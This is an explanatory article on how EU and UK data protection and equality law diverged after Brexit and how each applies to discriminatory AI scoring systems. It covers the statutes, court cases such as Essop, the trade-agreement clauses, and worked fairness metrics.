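# Data protection and equality law in the EU and the UK after Brexit, and what divergence means for AI fairness

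## The law the EU and the UK shared, and what it asks of an AI system

Data protection law governs what organisations may do with information about identifiable people. Equality law, often called anti-discrimination law, forbids employers, businesses and public bodies from treating people worse because of traits such as sex, race or disability. The United Kingdom joined the European Economic Community, later the European Union, in 1973, voted to leave in June 2016 and left on 31 January 2020. When it left, it had the same data protection regulation as the EU's member states, and its equality law closely resembled theirs.

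Both bodies of law apply to artificial intelligence, although legislators wrote most of the rules without AI in mind. The relevant systems are those that sort, score or reject people, such as programs that rank job applications or predict who will repay a loan. Developers usually build such a system by fitting a statistical model to records of past cases, and an organisation then applies the model to new people. For a court or regulator, AI fairness means measured differences in outcomes between groups of people and the legal duties those differences can trigger, although a difference alone need not break any law.

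In *What about fairness, bias and discrimination?*, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, describes a bank that trains a credit-risk model on the occupation, income, age and repayment record of previous borrowers. During testing, the bank finds that the model tends to give women lower scores. One possible reason is that fewer women applied for loans in the past, so the model fits the patterns that predict repayment by men and neglects those for women. It may then underrate women even if the women in the data repaid more often. Another possibility is that earlier loan officers turned women down out of prejudice and the model has learned to copy their decisions.

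Equality law concerns how women fare as a group against men, and whether the bank can justify the gap. Data protection law concerns whether the bank had a legal basis for using each applicant's data, whether she would have expected that use, and whether it harms her without good reason. The ICO warns that complying with one does not guarantee complying with the other. Koutsoviti Koumeri, Legast and colleagues (2023) point out in *Compatibility of Fairness Metrics with EU Non-Discrimination Laws* that people do not know they lost anything when an algorithm withholds a job advert from them, and that they will struggle to prove it without access to the data. Applicants therefore need both laws, because equality law gives them a claim and data protection law gives them a right to see the data an organisation holds about them.

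### Where the rules come from

The EU legislates mainly through regulations, which apply directly and in the same words in every member state, and directives, which set a result that each member state must write its own law to achieve. It used a regulation for data protection and directives for equality, so when the UK left, its data protection text was identical to the EU's but its discrimination law was only similar.

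The European Union's *General Data Protection Regulation* (2016), or GDPR, has applied since May 2018. In the UK, the Data Protection Act 2018 works alongside it. The Act settles matters that the GDPR left to national law, such as some of the conditions for using sensitive data, and sets separate rules for the police and the intelligence services.

Most EU equality law is in four directives, which protect some characteristics in more areas of life than others. The race directive, *Council Directive 2000/43/EC*, covers racial and ethnic origin in work, social security, healthcare, education, and goods and services offered to the public, including housing. The employment directive, *Council Directive 2000/78/EC*, covers religion or belief, disability, age and sexual orientation, but only in work and vocational training. *Directive 2006/54/EC* covers sex in employment, and *Council Directive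 2004/113/EC* covers it in goods and services, excluding education and the content of media and advertising. *The EU Race Directive*, by the legal scholar Erica Howard (2007), sets out the criticism that this arrangement puts racial and ethnic origin at the top of a hierarchy of protected grounds.

The hierarchy matters for AI because so much scoring happens outside the workplace. If a lender's model disadvantages applicants of one ethnic origin, the race directive applies. If it disadvantages women, the 2004 directive applies. If it disadvantages disabled people or people over seventy, none of the four directives applies, and they must look to national law. National law may protect them, because the directives set minimum requirements that member states may exceed. *Article 21*, a reference page from the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights, includes Slovakia's Antidiscrimination Act, whose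 list of grounds also includes marital status, language, political affiliation and property.

The UK also went further than the EU directives required. The *Equality Act 2010*, the main discrimination statute of Great Britain, lists nine protected characteristics: sex, race, age, disability, religion or belief, sexual orientation, gender reassignment, pregnancy and maternity, and marriage and civil partnership. It bans discrimination, with exceptions, in services and public functions, premises, work, education and associations, so a disabled loan applicant in Leeds who faces discrimination has a statutory claim that the EU directives alone would not give. The Act's definition of race includes nationality, while the race directive does not cover differences of treatment based on nationality. Most of the Act does not apply in Northern Ireland, which has its own equality statutes.

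The Charter of Fundamental Rights of the European Union ranks above the directives. Article 21 prohibits discrimination on any ground "such as" sex, race, genetic features, disability or age, and its list is open and longer than any in the directives. According to the official explanations that FRA reproduces, however, the article binds only the EU's own institutions, and member states when they are implementing EU law. Article 8 makes data protection a fundamental right.

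The UK has left the EU but not the Council of Europe, a separate and larger organisation that it helped to found in 1949. Newspapers often confuse the two, which distorts accounts of Brexit. The Council of Europe's best-known treaty is the European Convention on Human Rights (ECHR), and the European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg rules on complaints under it. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) in Luxembourg interprets EU law. Every EU member state is a party to the Convention, though the EU itself is not. The EU's Charter nevertheless draws on Council of Europe treaties. Its drafters used Article 14 of the Convention, on discrimination, as a source for Article 21 of the Charter, and FRA's *Article 8* lists the Convention and a 1981 Council of Europe treaty on automatic data processing among the origins of the Charter's data protection right.

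### Direct and indirect discrimination

Direct discrimination means treating one person less favourably than another because of a protected characteristic. Koutsoviti Koumeri and colleagues give the clear example of a company that refuses to hire a woman because of her gender. An employer would be in much the same position if it relied on a recruitment model that took applicants' sex as an input and marked women down for it.

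Under both the directives and the Equality Act, indirect discrimination occurs when an apparently neutral "provision, criterion or practice" puts people who share a characteristic at a particular disadvantage compared with others, and its user cannot justify it. Koutsoviti Koumeri and colleagues give the example of a minimum height of 180 centimetres for a job, which disadvantages women because they are shorter on average. The *Equality Act 2010 Explanatory Notes* (2010) add that a policy can qualify if it would put a person at a disadvantage if it were applied. Neither definition mentions intention, which helps anyone suing over a statistical model, since a model has no intentions to prove.

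Direct and indirect discrimination differ sharply in the defences available. For indirect discrimination, the user of the rule can escape liability by showing that it is, in the words of the Equality Act, "a proportionate means of achieving a legitimate aim". The wording in the directives is slightly stricter, requiring a legitimate aim and means that are "appropriate and necessary". In practice a court considers whether the aim is real and important enough, and whether something less harmful would have achieved it. Avoiding bad debts is clearly a legitimate aim for the bank. Necessity is harder to show, since a developer can often train another model of similar accuracy with a smaller gap between men and women, and a claimant's lawyer will ask why the bank did not use it.

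Direct discrimination cannot generally be justified, except when it is based on age. Under both the employment directive and the Equality Act, an employer who treats people differently by age may try to justify it. For the other characteristics there are only specific exceptions, such as a genuine occupational requirement for a particular job. Under the Act, a person who is not disabled also cannot claim discrimination merely because a disabled person was treated better. This allows employers and service providers to make reasonable adjustments, which are steps they must take to remove disadvantages for disabled people. The ICO suggests that one such adjustment could be to let a recruitment model take account of an applicant's disability.

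Accurate predictions do not justify direct discrimination either. Article 5 of the 2004 directive prohibited differences in insurance premiums and benefits that resulted from using sex as a pricing factor, but it let member states keep them where reliable actuarial data supported them. Insurers had such data, since young men do crash more cars. In 2011, in a case brought by the Belgian consumer association Test-Achats, the CJEU struck down the opt-out as incompatible with the Charter. From December 2012, insurers in the UK and the rest of the EU had to price new contracts without regard to sex. The judgment is a problem for anyone who defends a model on the ground that its predictions are correct.

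Deleting the sensitive column from the data often fails to prevent discrimination, because other variables can act as proxies for it. The ICO notes that if women in some sector more often work part-time, a model that uses working hours to recommend redundancies may discriminate by sex even if its data doesn't include sex. Postcode can similarly act as a proxy for race. Deleting the column therefore probably removes an employer's direct discrimination problem but leaves the indirect one.

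Statistics can also help a claimant prove discrimination in court. Under Article 8 of the race directive, a claimant has to establish facts from which a court may presume discrimination, and the respondent must then prove that there was none. The employment directive, the 2006 sex directive and the Equality Act have the same rule in substance. A recital to the race directive, part of its explanatory preamble, allows national rules under which claimants establish indirect discrimination by any means, including statistical evidence. A table of rejection rates by ethnic group could therefore provide much of the evidence a claimant needs, if the claimant can obtain one.

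### Fairness in data protection law, and special category data

Article 5 of the GDPR requires organisations to process personal data "lawfully, fairly and in a transparent manner". The UK's own version, the *United Kingdom General Data Protection Regulation*, uses the same wording. No article defines "fairly". The ICO's *How do we ensure fairness in AI?* (2023) offers a working definition, under which organisations should use personal data only in ways people would reasonably expect, and not in ways that have unjustified adverse effects on them. An organisation that uses AI to infer things about people must also make sure that the system is accurate enough and avoids discrimination. The ICO put this guidance under review after Parliament changed the law in 2025.

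On the ICO's reading, any use of personal data in AI that leads to unjust discrimination breaches the fairness principle, so a model can breach both bodies of law at once. But the principle also protects people whom the Equality Act does not. If the bank's model penalises applicants who live in rented rooms, they have no discrimination claim, because tenants are not a protected group, unless the rule disadvantages, say, one ethnic group more than others. They could still argue that the bank used their data unfairly. A lender could also approve men and women at identical rates and still act unfairly by using data that applicants never imagined it would see. There are many numerical measures of fairness between groups, some of which conflict with each other, and the ICO treats none of them as proof of compliance.

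Article 9 of the GDPR gives extra protection to a closed list of special categories of personal data. The list covers data about a person's health, sex life or sexual orientation, genetic data, and biometric data used to identify someone. It also covers data that reveals a person's racial or ethnic origin, political opinions, religious or philosophical beliefs, or trade union membership. Organisations may not process such data unless an exception applies, such as the person's explicit consent or a substantial public interest with a basis in law.

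Sex and age are not on the list, though both have long been protected characteristics in equality law. The two lists developed for different purposes and overlap only partly, as the table shows for the nine characteristics in the Equality Act.

| Protected characteristic in Great Britain | Fields in which the four EU directives apply | Special category data? |
|---|---|---|
| Race | Work, social protection, healthcare, education, goods and services, housing | Yes, as racial or ethnic origin |
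| Sex | Work; goods and services | No |
| Age | Work | No |
| Disability | Work | Where it concerns health |
| Religion or belief | Work | Yes |
| Sexual orientation | Work | Yes |
| Gender reassignment | Work, as a form of sex discrimination | Where it concerns health |
| Pregnancy and maternity | Work; goods and services, as a form of sex discrimination | Where it concerns health |
| Marriage and civil partnership | No directive lists it | No, though a civil partnership may reveal sexual orientation |

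The mismatch makes it legally easier to test a model for discrimination by sex or age than by race, the ground on which EU equality law is strongest. To find out whether a model disadvantages women, the bank needs to know which applicants are women, and it may record that under the ordinary data protection rules. To find out whether the model disadvantages people of Pakistani origin, it needs data on ethnic origin, which it may process only under an exception in Article 9. Article 9 also protects data on political opinions and trade union membership, although neither is in itself a protected characteristic under the Equality Act.

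A model may also infer a sensitive trait that it was not given. If it learns combinations of features that reveal someone's religion or ethnic origin clearly enough, the ICO considers that the organisation may be processing special category data, even unintentionally. Article 9 can therefore apply without the organisation noticing.

### Influence in both directions

Britain helped shape the equality law it shared with the EU, rather than simply receiving it from Europe. Parliament passed the Sex Discrimination Act 1975 shortly before the Community adopted its directive on equal treatment of men and women at work, in February 1976. Gender Equalities at 50, a University of Edinburgh project, describes the British statute as an influential model within Europe. Britain was a generation ahead on race. The Race Relations Act 1976 had already made both direct and indirect discrimination unlawful,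 as Jemima Coleman noted when explaining what the new race directive would mean in the UK. The directive's drafters broadly followed that Act. British ministers had taken the idea of indirect discrimination largely from American law, which had impressed the Home Secretary, Roy Jenkins.

EU law also shaped British law. The employment directive required member states to ban discrimination at work based on religion and sexual orientation by 2 December 2003, and based on age and disability by 2 December 2006, according to Brightmine's *EU Employment Framework Directive*, a guide for employers written before those deadlines. Britain already had a disability statute but no general ban on age discrimination at work. The definition of indirect discrimination went from Britain to the EU and came back broader. The 1976 Act had applied to a "requirement or condition", which let many informal practices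 escape, while today's Equality Act uses the European wording "provision, criterion or practice". The broader wording suits algorithms rather well, because a score may count against someone without being a requirement or condition.

The public sector equality duty, in section 149 of the Equality Act, is a British rule that does not derive from EU law. It requires public authorities to have "due regard" to the need to eliminate discrimination, advance equality of opportunity and foster good relations between groups. The duty originated in the response to the murder of Stephen Lawrence, a Black teenager, in London in 1993. The Macpherson Report of 1999 found institutional racism in the Metropolitan Police, and its recommendation led to the race equality duty of 2001, as Max Edelstyn recounts in an article for Britain's equality regulator. Gender Equalities at 50 dates the parallel duty on disability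 to 2006 and the one on gender to 2007. Doug Pyper (2013), in *The Public Sector Equality Duty and Equality Impact Assessments*, a House of Commons Library briefing, explains that section 149 replaced all three and extended the duty to the remaining protected characteristics, with marriage and civil partnership included only in certain circumstances.

The public sector equality duty requires a council that wants to buy a system for scoring benefit claims to consider beforehand how the system is likely to affect different groups. A court can find against the council for failing to do this, even if no claimant has shown that the scores discriminate. Once the council has properly considered the effects, it may still buy the system, provided that the system does not discriminate unlawfully. Parliament also made exceptions to the duty. According to the government's *Public sector equality duty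 guidance for public authorities*, immigration officers need not consider how to advance equality of opportunity in relation to age, religion or ethnic origin, but they must still do so for colour.

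## 2016 to 2020: which legal ties to the EU were cut and which were kept

The referendum of June 2016 did not change British data protection or equality law. EU law continued to apply in the UK until the transition period ended on 31 December 2020, eleven months after the UK left, so the GDPR took effect there as it did in the rest of the EU. Lawyers worried about what would happen after the transition, because EU law had force in the UK only through the European Communities Act 1972. If Parliament had repealed that Act and done nothing else, most of the rules on personal data would have disappeared, because the GDPR, as an EU regulation, had applied without Parliament enacting it. The Equality Act would have remained in force, but judges would not have known whether to keep following the European rulings they used to interpret it.

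The government decided to copy EU law into British law first and choose later what to change. In *Brexit: the EU data protection package* (2017), the House of Lords European Union Committee considered what would happen after that. Ministers had promised to "seek to maintain the stability of data transfers", but the committee was "struck by the lack of detail" on how they would do it, according to SCL's *House of Lords Committee Report on Brexit and Data Protection* (2017), a summary for technology lawyers. Think Digital Partners (2017) reported the committee's concern that the two sets of rules could diverge over time. Members feared a "non-tariff trade barrier", as quoted by SC Magazine, and recommended full regulatory equivalence with the EU. Copying EU law once could not maintain equivalence for long, because the EU would go on amending and interpreting its own version.

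### How the Withdrawal Act copied EU law

The *European Union (Withdrawal) Act 2018* repealed the European Communities Act 1972 but kept much EU-based law in force. Section 2 kept British legislation that implemented EU law or operated for that purpose, including the parts of the Equality Act that gave effect to the equality directives. Section 3 turned EU regulations, including the GDPR, into domestic law. Only the English text became domestic law, although judges may still consult the other language versions when interpreting it.

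Section 4 kept other EU rights that people could already enforce in British courts. For equality law the most important was Article 157 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, on equal pay for men and women. Edwin Coe's *Changes to the Equality Act 2010*, a law firm's guide, explains that the wording of the Equality Act required a woman to compare her pay with that of a man who worked for the same employer or an associated one, while Article 157 also let her choose a man with a different employer if a single body was responsible for the inequality and could put it right. Section 4 kept rights that came straight from a directive only if a court had recognised a right of that kind before the copying took place.

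Lawyers called the whole collection retained EU law, and since the start of 2024 it has been called assimilated law. The 2018 Act originally set the copying for the day the UK left, but in 2020 Parliament moved it to the end of the transition. British law therefore also took in the CJEU's judgments from the UK's first eleven months outside the EU. In April 2020, for example, the CJEU ruled on an Italian lawyer who had said on the radio that he would not hire gay people. It held that such remarks could be unlawful discrimination even though his firm had no vacancy open, and the ruling became part of the case law that British tribunals inherited.

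EU law also kept some of its old priority. Under section 5 of the European Union (Withdrawal) Act 2018, courts still had to prefer a retained EU rule to a conflicting British statute passed before 2021, but any later statute prevailed over the EU rule. The Retained EU Law (Revocation and Reform) Act 2023 abolished this priority at the end of 2023.

### The Charter and the Luxembourg court

Section 5(4) of the Act made one large exception to the copying of EU law by removing the Charter of Fundamental Rights from domestic law. Ministers argued that the Charter only gathered rights that already existed elsewhere in EU law, so section 5(5) let courts keep recognising any fundamental right that existed independently of it. But after a short overlap, Schedule 1 stopped courts from setting aside legislation because it conflicted with those rights.

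People with data protection claims lost a real protection when the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights stopped being part of UK law. Three users of Apple's Safari browser, for example, sued Google for tracking them without consent. The Data Protection Act 1998 generally allowed compensation for distress only to people who had also suffered financial or other material damage. In 2015 the Court of Appeal set that restriction aside because it conflicted with the Charter, and the claim went ahead. The CJEU had used the Charter in much the same way when it ended insurance pricing based on sex. The Human Rights Act 1998 gives British judges a weaker remedy when a statute conflicts with the ECHR. They can declare the two incompatible, but the statute stays in force until Parliament changes it.

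The Charter also has a separate right to data protection, in its Article 8, and the ECHR does not. The Strasbourg court protects personal data under Article 8 of the ECHR, which is the right to respect for private life.

The 2018 Act also changed the CJEU's role. Any British court could previously ask the CJEU what EU law meant, and had to follow the answer. Section 6 ended these references and split the CJEU's judgments by date (*European Union (Withdrawal) Act 2018*, sections 2 to 7, as in force on 31 December 2020). Judgments from before the end of 2020 still governed the interpretation of retained EU law, unless that law had been amended. British courts need not follow later judgments, but they "may have regard" to them where relevant. A judge can therefore adopt or reject the reasoning of a CJEU judgment from 2022.

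The Supreme Court could depart from the older judgments using the same test it applies to its own precedents. A 2020 amendment let ministers extend this freedom to other courts until the transition period ended. In the last weeks of that period, they extended it to the Court of Appeal and its counterparts in Scotland and Northern Ireland. Employment tribunals, county courts and the High Court, where most discrimination and data protection claims begin, still had to follow the older judgments.

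By the end of 2020, the CJEU had not ruled on Article 22 of the GDPR, which restricts automated decisions, so Britain inherited the article's text without any binding judgment on what it meant. The CJEU first interpreted the article three years later, when British courts could disregard its ruling.

### How the GDPR became the UK GDPR

The GDPR assigns tasks to the European Commission and refers throughout to "Member States", so a literal copy would not have worked. Section 8 of the 2018 Act therefore let ministers correct "deficiencies" that withdrawal caused in retained EU law. They could not use this power to amend the Human Rights Act.

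The Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport (DCMS) used powers under the European Union (Withdrawal) Act 2018 to make the *Data Protection, Privacy and Electronic Communications (Amendments etc) (EU Exit) Regulations 2019*. These define the UK GDPR as the version of the EU GDPR that section 3 of the Act made part of domestic law, and then amend it. The main amendments took effect on 31 December 2020, leaving two texts, the EU GDPR and the UK GDPR, with the same article numbers and almost the same wording.

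DCMS's *Explanatory Memorandum* (2019) to the regulations describes the changes as continuity. DCMS expected "no, or no significant, impact" on business and held no public consultation. Most of the edits support that description. They replaced references to EU institutions and member states with British equivalents. The Secretary of State took over the European Commission's power to decide which foreign countries protect data adequately. DCMS also deleted articles that permit member states to make their own rules, such as Article 88 on employees' data, because Parliament no longer needed permission. The substance of the rules that matter most for AI stayed the same: the fairness principle in Article 5, the protection of special category data in Article 9, and Article 22.

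A more significant deletion was that of Articles 60 to 75 of the GDPR, which require national regulators to cooperate on cross-border cases and create the European Data Protection Board, where the regulators agree common approaches. DCMS removed these articles because the ICO could no longer take part. The UK and EU texts began with the same meaning, but no institution was responsible for keeping it the same.

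Many organisations now have to comply with both the EU GDPR and the UK GDPR, because each applies to companies outside its territory that offer goods or services to people there or monitor their behaviour. If a London bank uses one credit model for customers in Leeds and Dublin, the UK GDPR protects the Leeds customers and the EU GDPR protects the Dublin customers. If the model treats both groups unfairly, the bank may face separate investigations in the UK and the EU.

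The UK could also control transfers of personal data only from the UK to the EU, which the 2019 regulations allowed to continue as before. Transfers from the EU to the UK depended on the EU. The trade agreement of December 2020 allowed these to continue for up to six months while the Commission considered whether to adopt an adequacy decision.

### The promise not to lower labour standards

This copying did not stop a later Parliament from changing the laws. The TUC (2020), the federation of British trade unions, had wanted the treaty with the EU to limit such changes through a non-regression clause, which stops either side from lowering its existing standards, and "dynamic alignment", under which the UK would keep pace as workers' rights improved across the EU. The *Trade and Cooperation Agreement*, which the two sides concluded on 24 December 2020, contains a non-regression clause but no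 dynamic alignment.

Under the clause, Article 387 in the treaty's chapter on labour and social standards, neither side may "weaken or reduce, in a manner affecting trade or investment", its labour and social protection below the level in place at the end of 2020. Article 386 lists the areas covered, including fundamental rights at work and fair working conditions, and excludes social security and pensions. It does not mention discrimination, but the legal scholar Tamara Hervey wrote in 2021 that fundamental rights at work "presumably" include equality rights, such as equal pay and protection from race and disability discrimination. Article 399 supports that reading because it includes the elimination of discrimination at work among the core labour standards that both sides promise to respect.

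Even on that reading, the clause covers only some uses of AI. It covers a program that ranks job applicants or sets wages, but not a bank's credit model or a council's system for scoring benefit claims. It is also unclear whether a worker's right to challenge an automated dismissal is an employment standard, because the right comes from data protection law.

A reduction in protection breaches Article 387 only if it affects trade or investment between the UK and the EU. If Parliament abolished indirect discrimination claims over recruitment software, the EU would have to connect that change to competition between British and European companies to prove a breach. Hervey points to the only known decision on similar wording, from a dispute between the United States and Guatemala. The arbitrators accepted that Guatemala had failed to enforce its own labour laws, but the United States still lost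 because it had not proved the necessary effect on trade. For most of the employers involved, it had not shown that the failures gave them a competitive advantage.

Federico Ortino of King's College London reached a more hopeful conclusion in a study for the TUC, *Protecting workers' rights using the EU-UK Trade and Cooperation Agreement*. According to the TUC's summary, Ortino thinks a weakening that has the potential to affect competition could be enough, and a single instance might suffice. No panel has yet interpreted the phrase under this treaty. My example would probably fail under the Guatemalan approach, because an employer saves little money by being free to use a biased recruitment program, but it would have a chance under Ortino's reading.

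The 2020 starting point is uncertain too. Hervey asks what happens if British law already fell short of EU law in 2020 without the CJEU having said so, and gives the definition of disability as a possible example. The EU has signed the UN convention on disability, and the CJEU recognises the convention's social model, which looks at the barriers society puts in people's way. The UK's definition does not follow that model. A panel would have to choose between the protection British workers had in 2020 and the protection EU law entitled them to.

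Only the EU and the UK can enforce Article 387. They must consult each other first, and if that fails, a panel of three experts reports on whether there has been a breach. The losing side need not follow the panel's recommendations. But if it does nothing to comply, the winner can ask for compensation or suspend some of its own obligations, most likely on trade, as the law professor Steve Peers explains in *Analysis 3 of the Brexit deal* (2021). The response must be in proportion to the harm. Disputes over Article 399 end with the panel's report, a process Peers calls "toothless".

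Article 5 of the treaty prevents individuals from relying on it in British courts. A woman rejected by a recruitment program could sue under whatever discrimination law Parliament had left in place, but she could not argue that Parliament had broken the treaty by weakening that law. She would have to rely on the European Commission to raise the issue as a trade dispute, and if the Commission won, the likely result would be tariffs on British goods rather than a remedy for her.

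The EU has raised Article 387 at least once, in October 2023, when it questioned a British law that allowed employers to require minimum levels of service during strikes. The UK replied that the law did not affect trade or investment. The matter went no further than discussion, and Parliament later repealed the law.

At the time of the deal, Boris Johnson, then prime minister, told the Sunday Telegraph that there would be no regression on workers' rights, as the law firm Blake Morgan recorded. Days before MPs debated the agreement, the think tank IPPR described its commitments as "considerably weaker than expected" in *Brexit deal leaves workers' rights and environmental protections at serious risk*. Johnson was describing what his own government intended, while IPPR had the stronger argument about what the treaty could make any later government do.

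### Which rules had which ties

The table shows the legal ties that the main rules for AI had at the end of 2020. A rule counts as tied to the EU if it came from EU law or if British courts had to interpret it in line with EU law.

| Rule | Where it is in UK law | Tie at the end of 2020 | What the tie consisted of |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated decisions | UK GDPR, Article 22 | EU | Copied text, with no CJEU judgment on the article |
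| Special category data | UK GDPR, Article 9, and Data Protection Act 2018 | EU | Copied text and older CJEU judgments; Parliament wrote some of the conditions for using the data |
| Indirect discrimination | Equality Act 2010, section 19 | EU where a directive applies, otherwise domestic | The four directives and older CJEU judgments |
| Equal pay | Equality Act 2010, sections 64 to 80 | EU | Article 157, the 2006 sex directive and older CJEU judgments |
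| Public sector equality duty | Equality Act 2010, section 149 | Domestic | None |
| Respect for private life | Human Rights Act 1998 | ECHR | Article 8 of the ECHR and the judgments of the Strasbourg court |

Indirect discrimination is hard to classify, because section 19 of the Equality Act was tied to EU law for some claims but not for others. The 2004 directive supported a woman's claim over a credit model, while a disabled person's claim over the same model relied only on domestic law. Where the EU tie existed, it could give people more protection than the words of the Act. Section 19 originally protected only claimants who had the protected characteristic themselves. In 2015, however, the CJEU held that a shopkeeper who was not Roma could also claim after an electricity company put its meters out of reach in a mostly Roma district of a Bulgarian town.

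The entries for the Equality Act describe Great Britain. Northern Ireland has a stronger tie to EU equality law under what is now the Windsor Framework. In Great Britain, the 2023 Act on retained EU law loosened the ties to EU law, but before that Act took effect, ministers wrote some CJEU rulings into the Equality Act. The ECHR tie does not depend on EU membership, but the EU can quickly end the part of the trade agreement on police and judicial cooperation if the UK leaves the Convention.

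### Four routes to divergence

From 1 January 2021 the laws could diverge in four ways, most visibly through British legislation. Section 7 of the 2018 Act gave the UK GDPR some protection, because ministers can amend it only where an Act gives them the power. Parliament can amend it freely, and did so in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025.

Court decisions can make EU and UK law diverge even when the text stays the same. The Supreme Court might deliberately and publicly depart from an old CJEU judgment. Less visibly, the CJEU might interpret a shared rule in a new way and British judges might not follow. Hervey notes that when the CJEU interprets EU law, in theory it "is stating what EU law has always meant". A 2024 judgment on a directive from 2000 therefore applies in the EU as if the directive had always had that meaning, while a British tribunal may go on applying the older understanding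 of the same words.

Guidance from regulators is the least noticed route, but it may matter most to a company testing a model, since few companies read judgments. The ICO used to write guidance with its European counterparts, including guidelines on automated decisions finished in 2018. The Lords committee wanted the government to start by securing the ICO a continuing role on the European Data Protection Board, according to a Wired-Gov notice of a debate on its report. The final deal did not provide one. The ICO now writes its own guidance on fairness in AI, separately from the Board, which writes for the EU.

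EU and UK law can also diverge when the EU changes its law and the UK does nothing. The 2018 Act expressly allowed for this. Under section 8(4), retained EU law is not deficient merely because it lacks a change that the EU made after the UK copied that law, so ministers could not use their power to correct deficiencies just to keep up with the EU. When the EU adopted the AI Act in 2024, for example, it gained rules on biased AI that the UK did not have, even though British law had not changed.

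The trade agreement partly addresses this kind of divergence. Under Article 411, either side may take proportionate measures to restore the balance if significant differences in labour and social standards have "material impacts on trade or investment". This can apply whether one side raises its standards or the other lowers them. Hervey doubted that the EU could ever prove such an impact. The article also covers the environment and subsidies, but not data protection or the use of AI outside work.

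## 2020 to 2024: how discrimination law was applied to algorithms

When the transition period ended, British courts and the CJEU had nearly the same tests for discrimination and hardly any experience of applying them to software. According to *Automated management, digital discrimination and the Equality Act 2010*, an article on employers' liability, no case had yet dealt directly with the subject, but the Act could already cover most of what goes wrong in automated management. Kelly-Lyth (2023) recounts in *Algorithmic discrimination at work* that ministers had taken the same view in 2018, when they resisted a proposal for a special rule on discriminatory automated decisions at work. Scholars tested this view by applying the existing definitions to algorithms, and a food courier in Oxfordshire tested it in an employment tribunal.

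### Two definitions of indirect discrimination

Someone who claims indirect discrimination must identify a "provision, criterion or practice", and in Kelly-Lyth's view the use of an algorithm easily counts as one. The rest of the test is almost the same under the EU directives and section 19 of the Equality Act.

| Element | EU directives | Section 19 of the Equality Act 2010 |
|---|---|---|
| The rule | An "apparently neutral" provision, criterion or practice | A provision, criterion or practice that also applies, or would apply, to people without the characteristic |
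| Effect on the group | Puts, or would put, its members at a particular disadvantage | The same |
| Effect on the claimant | Not mentioned | Puts, or would put, the claimant at that disadvantage too |
| Claimant's own characteristic | Not mentioned; the CJEU held in 2015 that a claimant need not share it | The claimant had to share it, until a later amendment |
| Defence | A legitimate aim, pursued by appropriate and necessary means | A proportionate means of achieving a legitimate aim |

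The British and European versions of the defence are closer than their wording suggests. In *Homer v Chief Constable of West Yorkshire Police* (2012), a case about age, the UK Supreme Court held that a rule must be both appropriate and reasonably necessary to be proportionate, which brings the British test close to the European one. Sargeant and Magnusson treat the two bodies of law as broadly the same in *Formalising Anti-Discrimination Law in Automated Decision Systems* (2024).

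Whether a claimant must have been personally disadvantaged affects who can challenge an algorithm in court. On 31 December 2020, the last day of the UK's transition period, a court in Bologna ruled against the delivery company Deliveroo over "Frank", an algorithm that ranked riders by reliability. Frank marked riders down for missing a booked shift without cancelling in time, whether they had overslept, fallen ill or gone on strike, and the court held that this indirectly discriminated against strikers. Trade unions brought the case without an individual rider as claimant, which EU equality directives permit member states to allow. In Great Britain, the equality commission can bring some cases itself, but otherwise a tribunal needs a claimant who has been disadvantaged by the rule and knows it.

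The Supreme Court's April 2017 decision in *Essop v Home Office* helps such a claimant considerably. The Home Office required staff to pass a Core Skills Assessment before promotion to certain grades. Black and minority ethnic candidates passed at about 40% of the rate of white candidates, and candidates aged 35 or over at about 37% of the rate of younger ones. Nobody could say why. The Court of Appeal held that the claimants had to explain the difference. The Supreme Court disagreed, and Lady Hale pointed out that none of the successive definitions of indirect discrimination had expressly required an explanation. Claimants must show that the rule causes the disadvantage, and they may do so with statistics. The rule need not disadvantage every member of the group. An employer can still defeat a claim by justifying the test or by showing that the candidate failed for an unrelated reason, such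 as turning up late.

The Core Skills Assessment was an ordinary exam, but the staff who failed it were in a very similar position to someone rejected by a machine-learning model. Such a model may combine hundreds of variables, and its developers may be unable to explain why it scores one group lower. If *Essop* had been decided the other way, almost every claim over such a model would have failed at the start.

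On justification, scholars disagree about how much the employer has to explain. Philipp Hacker, whose 2018 article Kelly-Lyth answers at length, thinks that prediction will often count as the legitimate aim, and that an employer need not account for the factors behind a score. If the model predicts better than human recruiters do, no equally effective alternative exists. Pablo Martínez-Ramil concluded in 2022 that most indirect discrimination by machine learning would pass the CJEU's proportionality test. Under Hacker's approach and *Essop* together, neither side would ever have to explain why women score lower.

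Kelly-Lyth replies that a model can be accurate because it predicts biased decisions. Suppose an employer trains a model on its successful recruits, and the model learns that they speak slowly, use active verbs and play certain sports. Its predictions are accurate if people with high scores go on to win good appraisals and quick promotion. But managers give the appraisals and promotions, and if they favour men, the model is predicting their favouritism. Kelly-Lyth accepts that existing judgments may support Hacker, but notes that nothing in the legislation requires courts to treat high accuracy as proof that a method is appropriate. They could ask the employer what slow speech has to do with the job. That seems the better reading, since a court that accepted accuracy alone would be treating past promotions as a neutral record of merit, which is often what is in dispute.

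### Measuring the gap

First, someone has to establish that a gap exists. Suppose an employer uses a screening tool on 1,000 applicants, some for engineering jobs and some for administrative ones.

| Applicants who pass | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Engineering | 270 of 450 (60%) | 60 of 100 (60%) |
| Administration | 30 of 150 (20%) | 60 of 300 (20%) |
| Everyone | 300 of 600 (50%) | 120 of 400 (30%) |

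The simplest measure is demographic parity, which requires equal pass rates:

P(pass | woman) = P(pass | man)

Here P(pass | woman) means the probability that an applicant passes, given that she is a woman. The tool fails, with 30% against 50%. Conditional demographic parity makes the same comparison among applicants who are alike in some further respect, in this case the role r:

P(pass | woman, role r) = P(pass | man, role r), for every role r

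The tool now satisfies the measure, passing 60% of both men and women in engineering and 20% of both in administration. The overall gap comes entirely from men and women applying for the two kinds of job in different proportions. Three-quarters of the men applied for engineering, which had the higher pass rate, so their overall rate is 0.75 × 60% + 0.25 × 20% = 50%. Only a quarter of the women applied for engineering, so their overall rate is 0.25 × 60% + 0.75 × 20% = 30%. This is an example of Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern vanishes or reverses when the data are divided into groups.

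Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2020), in *Why Fairness Cannot Be Automated*, rewrite the measures in a form that suits how European judges have tended to reason. Demographic disparity exists when the protected group's share of the people who lose out, D, is greater than its share of the people who benefit, A. Women are 280 of the 580 people the tool rejects, so D is 48%, and 120 of the 420 it passes, so A is 29%. Among the engineers both figures are 18%, and among the administrators both are 67%. A gap in one form always means a gap in the other.

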